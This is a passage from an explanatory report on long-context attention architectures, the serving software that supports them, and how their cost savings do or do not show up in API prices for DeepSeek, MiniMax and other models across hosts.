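MiniMax took that route with M3 in June 2026. It presents M3 as a model for coding and agentic work with a context of up to a million tokens. M3 uses MSA, the company's block-selecting design, and Sun co-authored the MSA paper. MSA avoids the main problems he had described. It keeps every token's keys and values, and Lai and colleagues chose ordinary softmax attention over the selected blocks so that they could reuse existing software and hardware.

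Their test at 128K tokens found no losses as large as those from sliding windows. The converted MSA model scored 45.0 on RULER's word-frequency tasks, against 46.4 for full attention, and 98.9 against 96.6 on finding multiple items. On variable tracking, which requires following a chain of assignments through the text, it scored 96.8 against 97.8. However, the test model had 109 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as M3, and MiniMax's earlier problem had appeared only at larger scale. MiniMax reports that at a million tokens, M3 is 9 times as fast as M2 in prefill and 15 times as fast in decode, though that length is far beyond M2's 192K-token window.

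Other developers have kept full attention. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models that all use grouped-query attention. The largest, with 375 billion parameters, ranks first or second on most agentic and coding tests in a comparison with four other open-weight models, including M3 and GLM-5.2, which both use sparse attention. Its main weakness is expert-level science. It also needs a large cache. With 61 layers and 8 KV heads of dimension 128, it stores 249,856 bytes per token at 16-bit precision, or 122 GiB for 524,288 tokens. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would need about 1.6 GiB for the same number of tokens at the same precision.

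### Claims of parity, and the tests that could refute them

Several teams report no loss from newer designs. When the South Korean company SK Telecom added DSA-style selection to a 688-billion-parameter model, the model's LongBench score went from 62.80 to 62.99, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The model also scored 94.6 on RULER at lengths up to 256K tokens. But MiniMax's first hybrid had also looked fine on LongBench, so the nearly unchanged score is weak evidence.

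The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says sliding-window hybrids can match or beat full attention if each head has a learned "attention sink", which lets the head give little or no weight to any token. MiniMax had tried adding sink tokens, and Sun says sinks did not cause its losses. Both teams may be right, since they used different kinds of sink and MiniMax was converting an existing model.

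*HySparse2* (2026) reports weaker results for sliding windows. The strongest reference model in its evaluation used full attention in every layer. Its sliding-window hybrid needed nine full-attention layers to avoid a significant loss of accuracy, while models whose other layers could also select distant tokens needed only five. Gao and colleagues, who developed the first version of that design, report that their 80-billion-parameter model beat full attention on nearly all benchmarks but was slightly behind on MMLU-Pro, DROP and ARC-C.

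The conversion method matters too. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) converts trained models into hybrids with one full-attention layer for every three Gated DeltaNet layers. It reports that the hybrids keep their reasoning and long-context ability while using about a quarter of the memory at 128K tokens. Simpler conversions of the same kind of model, to sliding windows or MLA, substantially weakened both abilities. However, the retrieval comparison used 32K tokens, a length at which MiniMax's sliding-window hybrid also looked perfect on RULER.

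Detecting a loss would require a test with inputs well beyond 32K tokens and answers that depend on many scattered items or on a chain of them. RULER's common-words task and MTOB revealed large losses in MiniMax's models. In GraphWalks, which *HySparse2* also uses, a model must trace several steps through a graph described in the prompt, so it tests chained lookups more directly than a search for one planted sentence does. The models being compared should also be trained in the same way.

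Sample size is also a problem. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. If two models each solve about half of them in a single run, and the runs are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, so the 4.5-point drop in MiniMax's table could be chance. Detecting a true difference of 2 points with reasonable confidence would take at least 5,000 tasks. Sun also complains that harder tasks take more computing to produce a statistically significant result.

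### Short prompts

No attention design can save more than attention costs in the first place. If attention accounts for a share f of the cost and a new design makes it s times cheaper, the new cost is

1 − f + f/s

times the old one. With f = 20%, making attention twice as cheap saves 10% and making it ten times as cheap saves 18%. Removing it altogether saves 20%, equivalent to a speedup of 1.25-fold.

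Attention's share is small for short prompts because most of the data read is weights. The table uses the earlier example of DeepSeek-V3 with 256 users, in which each generated token requires reading about 2.6 GB of weights. The third column shows the most that any change to attention could save, and the last shows what DSA would save.

| Context (tokens) | Cache read, full attention (GB) | Most that any design could save | Saved by DSA |
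| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 0.07 | 3% | None |
| 8,192 | 0.58 | 18% | 12% |
| 32,768 | 2.30 | 47% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 9.21 | 78% | 68% |

Below 2,048 tokens, DSA selects every token, so its indexer only adds work. At 1,024 tokens, running the indexer would raise memory traffic by about 0.3%.

A host can pack more short sessions into memory, which raises the cache's share of the traffic again, but eventually arithmetic replaces memory traffic as the limit. The eight-H100 server from the first section has room for 1,987 sessions of 1,024 tokens. At that load, reading all the weights and caches takes 24 milliseconds per step, while the arithmetic takes at least 35. Attention makes up only 1.4% of that arithmetic, so removing it would hardly shorten the step. Attention is also a small part of prefill, at about 5% of the arithmetic for an 8,192-token prompt in the same 70-billion-parameter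 model.

Sun estimates that, in theory, linear attention takes less compute than full attention once the context exceeds a few thousand tokens. A short chat may never reach that length, but Zhu and colleagues recorded a median of 119,000 cached tokens per step for coding agents.

### Why a faster algorithm can run slower

A design that needs less computation can still be slower if the serving software doesn't support it well. *Vortex* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example involving Quest, a method that adds selective reading to models trained with full attention. Quest's original code ran 44.4 times slower than full attention in SGLang, even though it included optimized routines for sparse attention. When Chen and colleagues built Quest into a modern serving system, it reached up to 2.98 times the throughput of full attention.

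Much of the difficulty comes from how servers store the cache. To avoid wasting memory, they divide the cache into small pages that can sit anywhere in HBM, and keep a table of where each session's pages are. Code that needs a session's keys in one continuous stretch can't use this layout. It may also lack prefix caching, in which sessions that begin with the same text share the stored result for that text.

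### What vLLM built for DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V4 makes paging harder because the server has to store several kinds of data: entries merged at two ratios, sliding windows, indexer keys, and incomplete groups of tokens that the model hasn't merged yet. If each kind had its own memory pool, one pool could run out while space in another went unused.

vLLM solved this by giving every compressed layer the same logical block, which covers 256 token positions. In a layer that merges 4 tokens, the block holds 64 entries, and in a layer that merges 128, it holds 2. The program can then track the progress of a session in one unit for all layers. The developers also chose the block dimensions so that all the kinds of data fit into just three page sizes, each with a shared pool.

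vLLM handles half-finished groups differently, storing them in a buffer that it treats as a sliding window of 8 or 128 tokens. This works because the buffer has a fixed size and moves forward with the text, so the existing code for sliding windows can manage it. The developers first considered a separate buffer for each session, but the program would have had to save and restore that buffer whenever sessions shared a prefix, and send it separately when prefill and decode ran on different machines.

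The model also requires many small operations, each of which would normally read its input from HBM and write the result back. vLLM fused several of them into single routines, or kernels. One kernel merges tokens, normalizes the result, adds position information and writes it to the cache, and is 1.4 to 3 times as fast as the separate steps. Two others brought 2- to 3-fold and 10- to 20-fold speedups, but all three kernels cover only small parts of the model. Running independent steps at the same time cut the whole model's latency by 5–6% at small batch sizes. The developers called the release initial support, with two more kernels still to come.

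### Reusing prefixes and undoing drafts

Prefix caching is simple with full attention. If a new request shares its first 10,000 tokens with an earlier one, the server reuses the first 10,000 cached entries and ignores the rest. With V4, the shared part may end in the middle of a merged group, whose entry would then include tokens from the earlier request that the new one doesn't share. vLLM therefore allows reuse only up to a multiple of 256 tokens, which is also a multiple of both group sizes, so the server reprocesses at most 255 shared tokens.

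Recurrent layers make it harder to reuse work from earlier requests. Their memory reflects everything up to the latest token, and the server can't work backward from it to an earlier point. It can resume only from a point where it saved a copy. In Kimi K3, one copy across all 69 recurrent layers takes up 434 MB, as much as the attention cache for about 15,700 tokens. Saving a copy every 256 tokens would take about 61 times as much space as the attention cache. A host therefore has to save copies sparingly, and when a request branches off between two of them, the server must reprocess the text that follows the earlier copy.

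Speculative decoding runs into the same problem, because the main model usually rejects some draft tokens. With an ordinary cache, the server deletes their entries. A recurrent layer has already mixed them into its state, so the server needs an earlier copy of that state or a way to recompute it. In V4, a rejected token may already be part of a merged entry.

Some systems draft a tree of several alternative continuations at once, so that one wrong guess doesn't invalidate everything after it. Liu and Li (2026), in *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference*, explain that each branch of the tree compresses into a different state. Their system, built at Baidu on SGLang, keeps these states in a temporary area and updates the permanent cache only after the model accepts a branch.

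They tested it on V4-Flash with math problems, coding problems and ordinary chat. When checking up to eight tokens per round, the model accepted 2.83 to 3.41 on average, compared with 2.39 to 2.84 for a single chain of drafts. Throughput rose by up to about 18.5%, with the largest gains on less predictable text and at small to medium batch sizes. Speculative decoding can therefore work well with a compressed cache, but it requires extra code.

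### The memory that indexer keys take up

Sparse attention reads little of the cache in each step, so a server can move most of it to ordinary memory and keep only recently used entries in HBM. HiSparse and ECHO, two earlier systems, do this. But the indexer still has to score the whole context, so both systems keep all the indexer's keys in HBM. *LeanSparse* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that for V4-Flash at 512K tokens, each layer's indexer keys take up 7.2 times as much space as HiSparse's buffer for the selected entries.

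LeanSparse moves the indexer keys out of HBM as well and leaves a short code there for each. A key with its scale factor takes 132 bytes, while its code takes 32. At each step, the server uses the codes to find about 2,048 promising entries, fetches any of their full keys that aren't already in HBM, and uses exact scores to choose the final 512. In an offline test on coding sessions, choosing directly from the codes found only 77.4% of the entries that the normal indexer would have picked. Rescoring with the full keys raised this to 99.5%.

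On four H100s, LeanSparse served 2.05 to 2.95 times as many sessions at once as HiSparse. Its decode throughput was 1.36 times HiSparse's at 200K tokens and 2.14 times at 950K. With equal numbers of sessions, the extra pass made each step 3.8% longer than with HiSparse at 200K tokens, but steps took 19.6% less time at 950K.

Pan and colleagues also replayed 128 long coding sessions and compared the system with ECHO. The median wait for the first token of a reply fell from 21.6 seconds to 0.6, mainly because new requests no longer had to wait for a large block of memory to become free. Later tokens took 82 milliseconds each instead of 66, because more sessions were sharing the chips. The median session still finished 17.7% sooner, and total throughput rose by 10.2%. Accuracy on four tests stayed within half a point of unmodified SGLang's.

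### Why independent hosts depend on open software

A developer such as DeepSeek can design a model and its serving system together. An independent host that downloads the weights has to write its own serving software or rely on open programs such as vLLM and SGLang. If that software can't reuse prefixes for a new kind of layer, the host has to run a full prefill at every step of an agent's session, which can cost more than the architecture saves.

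Serving software usually supports basic use of a new model quickly. LMSYS's *No Free Lunch* (2025) announced that SGLang could run MiniMax-M2 on its release day, and vLLM announced release-day support for M3. But M3 needed more work, and according to vLLM, the hard part was making the new sparse attention work with prefix caching, speculative decoding and the model's other new features.

Engineers often have to redo optimizations for each new architecture. The public version of ECHO didn't support DeepSeek-V4, so Pan and colleagues had to write their own version to test against. HiSparse can only run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, which means storing the model's weights twice. Until optimized code for an architecture reaches the open serving programs, two hosts with the same weights and chips can have quite different costs per token. A developer can narrow this gap by publishing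 its own code, as MiniMax did with the MSA kernel.

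## From lower serving cost to lower prices across hosts

When a new design makes a model cheaper to serve, the host can lower its prices or keep the savings. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp is the closest thing to a controlled test of which happens, because its architecture differs from V3.1-Terminus only in its sparse attention. DeepSeek published cost estimates for both designs and cut its prices on the day of release.

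### The V3.2-Exp price cut

*DeepSeek-V3.2* estimates costs from benchmarks of DeepSeek's live service on Nvidia H800 chips, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. The Decoder's *Deepseek slashes API prices by up to 75 percent* reports that the new design made prefill about 3.5 times cheaper and decode 6 to 7 times cheaper at 128K tokens of context. A different rent would change both models' costs by the same proportion, so it wouldn't affect these ratios.

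DeepSeek (2025) announced a price cut of more than half for its API, the service through which developers send requests to its models. The table uses The Decoder's figures, in dollars per million tokens.

| | V3.1-Terminus | V3.2-Exp | Price cut | Cost saving at 128K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cached input | $0.07 | $0.028 | 60% | Not reported |
| Fresh input | $0.56 | $0.28 | 50% | About 71% |
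| Output | $1.68 | $0.42 | 75% | 83–86% |

For requests near 128K tokens, DeepSeek's prices fell by less than its costs. But DeepSeek charges the same rates at every context length, and sparse attention saves much less on short prompts (about 12% of decode's memory traffic at 8,192 tokens, by the previous section's estimate). Customers with short prompts got 75% off output that had become only slightly cheaper to produce. Outsiders don't know how long DeepSeek's typical request was, so they can't tell whether the price cut was larger or smaller than the average cost saving.

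The cut also looks large partly because DeepSeek had raised its prices a few weeks earlier. *Important Update* (2025), an email to DeepSeek's customers, announced the $0.56 rate for fresh input from September 4 and the end of off-peak discounts. An older copy of the *Models & Pricing* page lists the previous chat model, V3, at $0.27 for fresh input and $1.10 for output, with half-price rates at night. So V3.2-Exp only returned fresh input to about V3's daytime price, but it made output 62% cheaper. Customers of DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, gained more because they had paid $0.55 for fresh input and $2.19 for output.

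The sources disagree about V3.1's output price. The email lists it as $1.12, not $1.68, which would make the cut in output price 63% instead of 75%.

### V4.1-Flash and the August price rise

DeepSeek also credits architecture for the prices of V4.1-Flash, released on September 10, 2026. It wrote that the model "lets us serve more users at a lower cost" and that the company was passing on the savings. During off-peak hours, a million tokens cost $0.003 for cached input, $0.15 for fresh input and $0.60 for output (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). Rates double during peak hours, which are 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time on weekdays, or 35 of the week's 168 hours.

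Just before the release, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page listed V4-Flash's off-peak rates as $0.007 for cached input, $0.22 for fresh input and $0.66 for output. The new rates are lower by 57%, 32% and 9%, respectively. Prices in yuan, which exchange rates don't affect, fell by nearly the same percentages. Internet Info Agency (2026) gives V4-Flash's August rates as 0.05, 1.5 and 4.5 yuan, and 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek官宣调整flash系列模型定价* (2026) gives the September rates as 0.02, 1 and 4 yuan.

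These cuts fit the changes in the design, which supports DeepSeek's explanation, at least for how it set the three rates relative to each other. The price of cached input fell most, in line with V4.1-Flash's much smaller cache. The price of fresh input fell by about a third, and the model now uses 8 billion parameters for each input token, down from 13 billion. The output price barely moved, and the model uses 16 billion parameters for each output token, up from 13 billion.

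Over a longer period, architecture and price match much less closely. DeepSeek launched V4-Flash in April 2026 at $0.14 for fresh input and $0.28 for output (Willison, *DeepSeek V4*, 2026). The launch price for cached input was 0.2 yuan, or about $0.03 (Song, *DeepSeek unveils 1M-context V4 model, open-sources system*). DeepSeek later cut that rate to $0.0028 (ChangeRadar, *DeepSeek*, 2026), then raised all three rates on August 16.

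The table shows how these changes affect an example agent session with 10 million cached tokens, 200,000 fresh tokens and 50,000 output tokens. An agent would reread 10 million cached tokens in about 84 steps of the median size that Zhu and colleagues recorded.

| Price list | Cached | Fresh | Output | Cost of session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V3.1-Terminus, September 2025 | $0.07 | $0.56 | $1.68 | $0.90 |
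| V3.2-Exp, from September 29, 2025 | $0.028 | $0.28 | $0.42 | $0.36 |
| V4-Flash, April 2026 | About $0.03 | $0.14 | $0.28 | About $0.32 |
| V4-Flash, before August 16, 2026 | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.07 |
| V4-Flash, from August 16, off-peak | $0.007 | $0.22 | $0.66 | $0.15 |
| V4.1-Flash, from September 10, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.09 |

The session costs a tenth of what it did a year earlier, but slightly more than it did in early August on the older architecture. V4.1-Flash mostly reversed August's rise in input prices, but output still costs more than twice its April price. V4.1-Flash is a larger and more capable model, so customers get more for each token.

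V4-Pro's price changed even more, though its attention design stayed the same. It launched at $1.74 for fresh input and $3.48 for output. DeepSeek soon offered it at a quarter of that price and made the discount permanent in May (Cheng, 2026, *DeepSeek to maintain steep discounts*). In August the output price rose from $0.87 to $1.98 off-peak and $3.96 at peak, with the peak price higher than at launch.

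Efficient attention doesn't prevent price rises when demand grows faster than the supply of chips. DeepSeek said it raised prices "to allocate resources more reasonably", according to *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026). *China's DeepSeek Warns of 'Significant' Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* (Xu, 2026) describes a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek had several outages in 2026, including one of about four hours on July 22. Before DeepSeek's increase, Tencent Cloud had raised its API prices twice that year and Zhipu (the company behind the GLM models) three times.

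### What caching does to an agent's bill

At V4.1-Flash's off-peak rates, the three parts of the example session cost the same:

- 10 million cached tokens at $0.003 per million: $0.03
- 200,000 fresh tokens at $0.15 per million: $0.03
- 50,000 output tokens at $0.60 per million: $0.03

The session costs $0.09 in total, or $0.18 at peak. Without caching, the host would charge the full input rate for all 10.2 million input tokens, and the session would cost $1.56, about 17 times the off-peak total.

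DeepSeek charges one-fiftieth as much for cached input as for fresh input, while most providers charge about a tenth. If DeepSeek charged a tenth, the same session would cost $0.21. The compact cache probably benefits customers most through this discount on cached input.

At the cached rates Franzen lists for competing models, and with no extra charge for storing the cache, the session would cost $4.35 on Kimi K3, $5.80 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $7.25 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Kimi K3's hybrid design also lowers serving costs, yet Moonshot charges about 48 times as much for this session as DeepSeek does. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, 6.5 times as many as V4.1-Flash uses for output, so each token needs more arithmetic. The rest of the price gap must come from other costs, margins or what customers are willing to pay.

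### How open weights put hosts in competition

DeepSeek releases V4.1-Flash under the MIT license, which lets anyone download the weights and use them commercially. Hosts don't have to recover the cost of training the model. They also sell nearly the same product, so customers have little reason to stay with one host if another charges less. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many hosts through one API, make switching even easier.

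Hosts still need some hardware to enter the market. Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud company, puts the practical minimum for V4.1-Flash at a server with eight GPUs, compared with two Nvidia H200s for V4-Flash. V4.1-Flash has a smaller cache, but its weights take up much more memory.

On October 8, 2026, four weeks after the release, ModelIndex's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 31 providers, a count that includes second offers from a few hosts. The table shows nine of them, ordered by the cost of the example session.

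| Host | Cached | Fresh | Output | Session | Precision | Tokens per second | Uptime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StreamLake | $0.003 | $0.144 | $0.576 | $0.09 | 8-bit | 119 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | $0.004 | $0.14 | $0.42 | $0.09 | 8-bit | 145 | 100% |
| DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.09 | Not stated | Not listed | 100% |
| Relace | $0.01 | $0.018 | $1.00 | $0.15 | Not stated | 23 | 100% |
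| Fireworks | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.18 | Not stated | 48 | 82.9% |
| Decart | $0.018 | $0.09 | $0.18 | $0.21 | 4-bit | Not listed | 97.5% |
| CoreWeave | $0.03 | $0.20 | $0.65 | $0.37 | 8-bit | 189 | 99.9% |
| Modal | $0.03 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.42 | Not stated | 170 | 100% |
| Wafer | $0.044 | $0.045 | $1.20 | $0.51 | Not stated | 94 | 100% |

Fresh input costs 17 times as much at Modal as at Relace, but for an agent the price of cached input matters more. Wafer has one of the lowest prices for fresh input but the highest session cost in the table, because it gives almost no discount for cached tokens. ModelIndex's headline offer, "$0.018 in / $0.18 out via Relace", combines the lowest input price, from Relace, with the lowest output price, from Decart. Relace charges $1.00 for output.

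Some hosts may charge ten times DeepSeek's rate for cached input because their serving systems store and reload paused sessions less efficiently. In that case, their customers get only part of the architecture's savings.

Many hosts also seem to base their prices on DeepSeek's. At least eleven each apply a single multiple to DeepSeek's off-peak rates for both fresh input and output. AtlasCloud charges 0.94 times those rates, StreamLake 0.96, GMICloud 1.2, Novita 1.3, Phala 1.4 and DigitalOcean 1.5. Alibaba, Baidu, BaseTen, Fireworks and Modal all charge exactly double, which equals DeepSeek's peak rates. These hosts probably start from DeepSeek's prices and add a markup or discount, since eleven hosts working from their own costs would be unlikely to produce this pattern. A price cut by DeepSeek can therefore spread to other hosts before their own costs have changed, and their prices are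 a weaker guide to serving costs than prices in a fully competitive market would be.

### How far the listed prices can be trusted

The prices for DeepSeek's own service are well confirmed. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017* (2026), a page for the model's October update, lists the same three off-peak rates. OpenRouter notes that customers often pay well below the listed price because of caching and discounts.

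Other hosts' prices are less certain. The software company Merge's page *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists the same DeepInfra rates as ModelIndex but labels them a 30% promotional discount, which implies regular prices of $0.20 for fresh input and $0.60 for output. For Fireworks, Merge lists $0.22 and $0.66, while ModelIndex lists $0.30 and $1.20. The two sites may have recorded their prices on different days.

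Prices can also change daily. *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (overfeed.news, 2026) tracked OpenRouter's listed price for the October version of V4.1-Flash. The price changed six times between November 17 and 26, going from $0.02 for fresh input and $0.108 for output to $0.15 and $0.60, with several reversals. A listing that switches between different hosts' offers seems a likelier cause than price changes by DeepSeek, which is the site's explanation, since the highest prices match DeepSeek's usual off-peak rates.

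### Differences in precision, speed and data retention

Hosts can serve the same weights at different precisions. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the memory traffic from reading them but may make the answers less accurate. Decart and Sail Research, which both list 4-bit versions of V4.1-Flash, charge less than DeepSeek for fresh input. But Morph lists an 8-bit version at $0.023, less than either, so precision explains only part of the price differences. Many hosts don't state their precision, which makes their offers hard to compare.

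Speed also affects a host's costs, because generating text faster for each user usually requires smaller batches. ModelIndex measured speeds from 23 tokens a second at Relace to 218 at Makora, which charges $0.27 for fresh input and $1.15 for output. But high prices don't guarantee fast service. Fireworks charged more than twice as much as DeepInfra and was a third as fast, and its uptime was only 82.9%.

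One host, CheaperInference, charged more for zero data retention, under which it does not keep customers' data. Its standard service cost $0.07 for fresh input and $0.30 for output. The version with zero data retention cost $0.14 and $0.54, and was slower, at 45 tokens a second compared with 135. The two versions may run on different hardware, so privacy may not account for the whole price difference. Large companies may also pay more for contracts, support or servers in a particular country, which price tables don't show.

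### Why Muse Spark Open costs the same everywhere

Meta's Muse Spark Open shows that open weights don't lead to price competition immediately. Meta released the model on October 15, 2026, and a day later ModelIndex's *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five hosts: BaseTen, Fireworks, Modal, Nebius and Together. All five charged $1.25 for fresh input and $4.25 for output, the same as Meta charges for Muse Spark 1.3. The four that listed a cached rate all charged $0.15.

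The license may be one reason. Users have to request access to download Muse Spark Open, and ModelIndex lists its license only as "other", whereas V4.1-Flash has the permissive MIT license. A custom license can restrict who sells a model or require hosts to share revenue with the developer. It is unclear whether Meta's license does either.

Timing may matter at least as much, because V4.1-Flash had been out for four weeks and Muse Spark Open for one day. The choice of hosts also matters. BaseTen, Fireworks and Modal also charge identical prices for V4.1-Flash, again matching one of the developer's own rates. Muse Spark Open lacked the discounters that undercut those three hosts on V4.1-Flash. Its size, 816 billion parameters with 42 billion active, may have kept some of them away. If the five prices stayed the same for months, that would be much better evidence that the license limits competition.

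### Margins, subsidies, power and idle chips

A very low price may mean that the host is losing money, but a rough calculation suggests that V4.1-Flash's off-peak rates could cover the cost of renting the chips, at least on a busy server.

The server with eight H100s from the first section costs $16 an hour. At $0.09 per example session, it has to serve 178 sessions an hour to cover its rent, or generate about 2,500 output tokens a second. V4-Flash's download is 160 GB for 284 billion parameters. If V4.1-Flash's weights are equally compact, they take up about 310 GB. At 30% of the chips' stated bandwidth, the share that Epoch AI found in real benchmarks, the server can read the weights 26 times a second, so it needs about 95 sessions generating text at once. With 119,000 tokens of context each, the sessions' long-range caches would together take up 10 GB, which fits easily. Multiplying the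 fresh input by the weights would add two minutes of computation per hour.

The estimate leaves out idle hours, storage, staff, networking and the cost of training the model. It also assumes each user gets 26 tokens a second, while OpenRouter measured 150 on DeepSeek's service. DeepSeek may reach that speed with speculative decoding, or by spreading the model over more chips, which usually raises the cost per token. A small profit is plausible, but the calculation doesn't establish one.

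There is little direct evidence of subsidies, although temporary discounts are common. Besides DeepInfra's promotion, Meituan was selling its LongCat-2.0 model for $0.30 and $1.20 in September, compared with standard rates of $0.75 and $2.95. Meta offers a "Contributor" version of Muse Spark 1.3 for $0.10 and $0.20, less than a tenth of the normal rates. The name suggests that these customers provide data in return for the discount. According to Rai, DeepSeek was raising money and preparing to go public, which gave it reasons both to gain users and to show investors a profit. Semafor's *DeepSeek warns of price increase* (2026) describes the August increase as balancing the company's reputation for low prices against its need to earn money.

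Analysts at KB Securities, quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Announces API Price Hike* (2026), saw the increase as a move from "ultra-low" to "low" prices and expected the oversupply of Chinese AI services to continue. This seems to conflict with Xu's account of scarce computing power, but both could be true if many companies offer similar models while the most popular ones run out of chips.

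The cost of the example session differs almost sixfold between hosts, and cheap electricity can explain very little of that difference. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, electricity accounts for about $1 of the $16 hourly rent. Halving the electricity price would lower the hourly rent by about 3%.

Idle chips matter more, because once a host has paid for its servers, serving another customer at a quiet time costs little beyond power, so even a low price brings in useful revenue. Chen reported in *AI by night* that DeepSeek offered night discounts of up to 75% in 2025, when daytime demand was straining its servers. DeepSeek's current half-price rates serve the same purpose. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* page lists the older model at $0.09 for fresh input and $0.18 for output with an immediate answer, and about half as much if the customer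 can wait 24 hours.

Spare capacity may also explain some of the lowest prices for older models. On October 4, ModelIndex's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0423 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 19 providers that still sold the April version of V4-Flash. One of them, StreamLake, charged $0.028 for fresh input and $0.056 for output, exactly a fifth of DeepSeek's launch prices. Its output price was about a twelfth of DeepSeek's last off-peak price for V4-Flash, but its cached rate of $0.006 was close to DeepSeek's final $0.007. The example session would cost $0.07 at StreamLake, about half of what it would cost at DeepSeek's last off-peak prices, so agents would save much less than the output price suggests.

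### Closed models have become cheaper too

Companies that keep their weights private have also cut prices. On September 22, 2026, twelve days after the release of V4.1-Flash, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, and GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10. Franzen calculates that Sol costs half as much as its predecessor, and that Luna's price fell by 50% for input and 58% for output (*OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026). OpenAI said the new prices are permanent and attributed the cuts to improvements in inference (running the trained model) and caching.

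Luna's prices for fresh input and output are lower than DeepSeek's off-peak rates for V4.1-Flash, so a very low price doesn't require open weights or a published attention design. OpenAI's explanation is consistent with sparse attention, but also with better serving software, newer chips or a smaller model.

Competition is another likely cause. Semafor linked an earlier price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna to pressure from cheap Chinese models. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* covered a conference where speakers said open models and cheaper releases from OpenAI and Anthropic were helping businesses control their spending. Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 5's introductory price of $2 and $10 permanent in August. Franzen puts GPT-6 Sol at half the token price of Claude Opus 5.5, which implies that Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, down from $5 and $25 for Opus 5.

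Prices for the most capable models have stayed much higher. In August, Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5, which few if any open-weight models could replace on the hardest tasks.

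## How much of the fall in price comes from architecture

DeepSeek cut V3.2-Exp's prices by more than half after changing only the attention design. Across the market, the price of a given level of AI performance falls by much more than that every year. Competition and better chips, training methods and serving software all contribute. Researchers have measured the total fall several times, but splitting it among these causes is much harder.

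### Price per token and price per task

To track prices at constant capability, researchers pick a benchmark score and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. They can compare either the price per token or the cost of running the whole benchmark. The two can move in opposite directions, because

cost of a task = tokens used × price per token

and models differ widely in how many tokens they use. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, can charge less per token and still cost more per question.

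Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o4-mini generated about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million tokens, at roughly a third of the cost. Since the number of tokens fell more than eightfold, the price per token must have nearly tripled, so an index of token prices would show a steep rise even though the same result became much cheaper.

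### Estimates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. For each new record score on six benchmarks, it listed the models that set a new low price for reaching that score, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of price over time. It used prices per token, left out reasoning models and accepted trends with as few as four data points.

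A few price cuts in quick succession can produce a huge annual rate of decline. The price of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell from $6.00 per million tokens in June 2024 to $0.18 in February 2025. That is a 33-fold fall in less than eight months, and at that rate the price would fall about 260-fold in a full year. The price of matching GPT-3 on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell more slowly, from $60 to $0.07 over almost three years, or about tenfold a year.

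By February 2026, Epoch AI estimated the trend at "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year. It called its 2025 figures weak evidence because they ignored reasoning models and were probably unusually vulnerable to models being trained on benchmark questions or tuned to do well on them.

The newest estimate is somewhat higher. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given score on each of five benchmarks, covering math, science and games of skill, has fallen on average by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on math problems and 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles.

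Prices also fall faster for scores that models have only recently reached. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competitors and better technology bring the price down. The slowdown in price declines probably explains some of the spread in published estimates, since studies of recently reached scores will find a faster fall than studies of older ones.

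### Separating algorithms from chips and competition

MIT researchers Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tried to divide the fall in price among its causes in *The Price of Progress*. They used the Internet Archive to recover price lists from the testing company Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the lowest price any host charged by the number of tokens the model had used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs to get the cost of running the benchmark. Their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 price points from 93 models. The others cover AIME-style math problems and SWE-bench Verified.

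For each benchmark, they fitted

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + error

where t is time in years and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The logit spreads out scores near 0% and 100%, where a small gain in points can represent a large gain in ability. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in log cost at a fixed score. A β₂ of −1.67, for example, means that costs fall by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

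The main sample includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. In this sample, costs fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on AIME. The estimated fall on SWE-bench Verified was 4.7-fold a year, but there were so few models that the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, which means costs may not have fallen at all.

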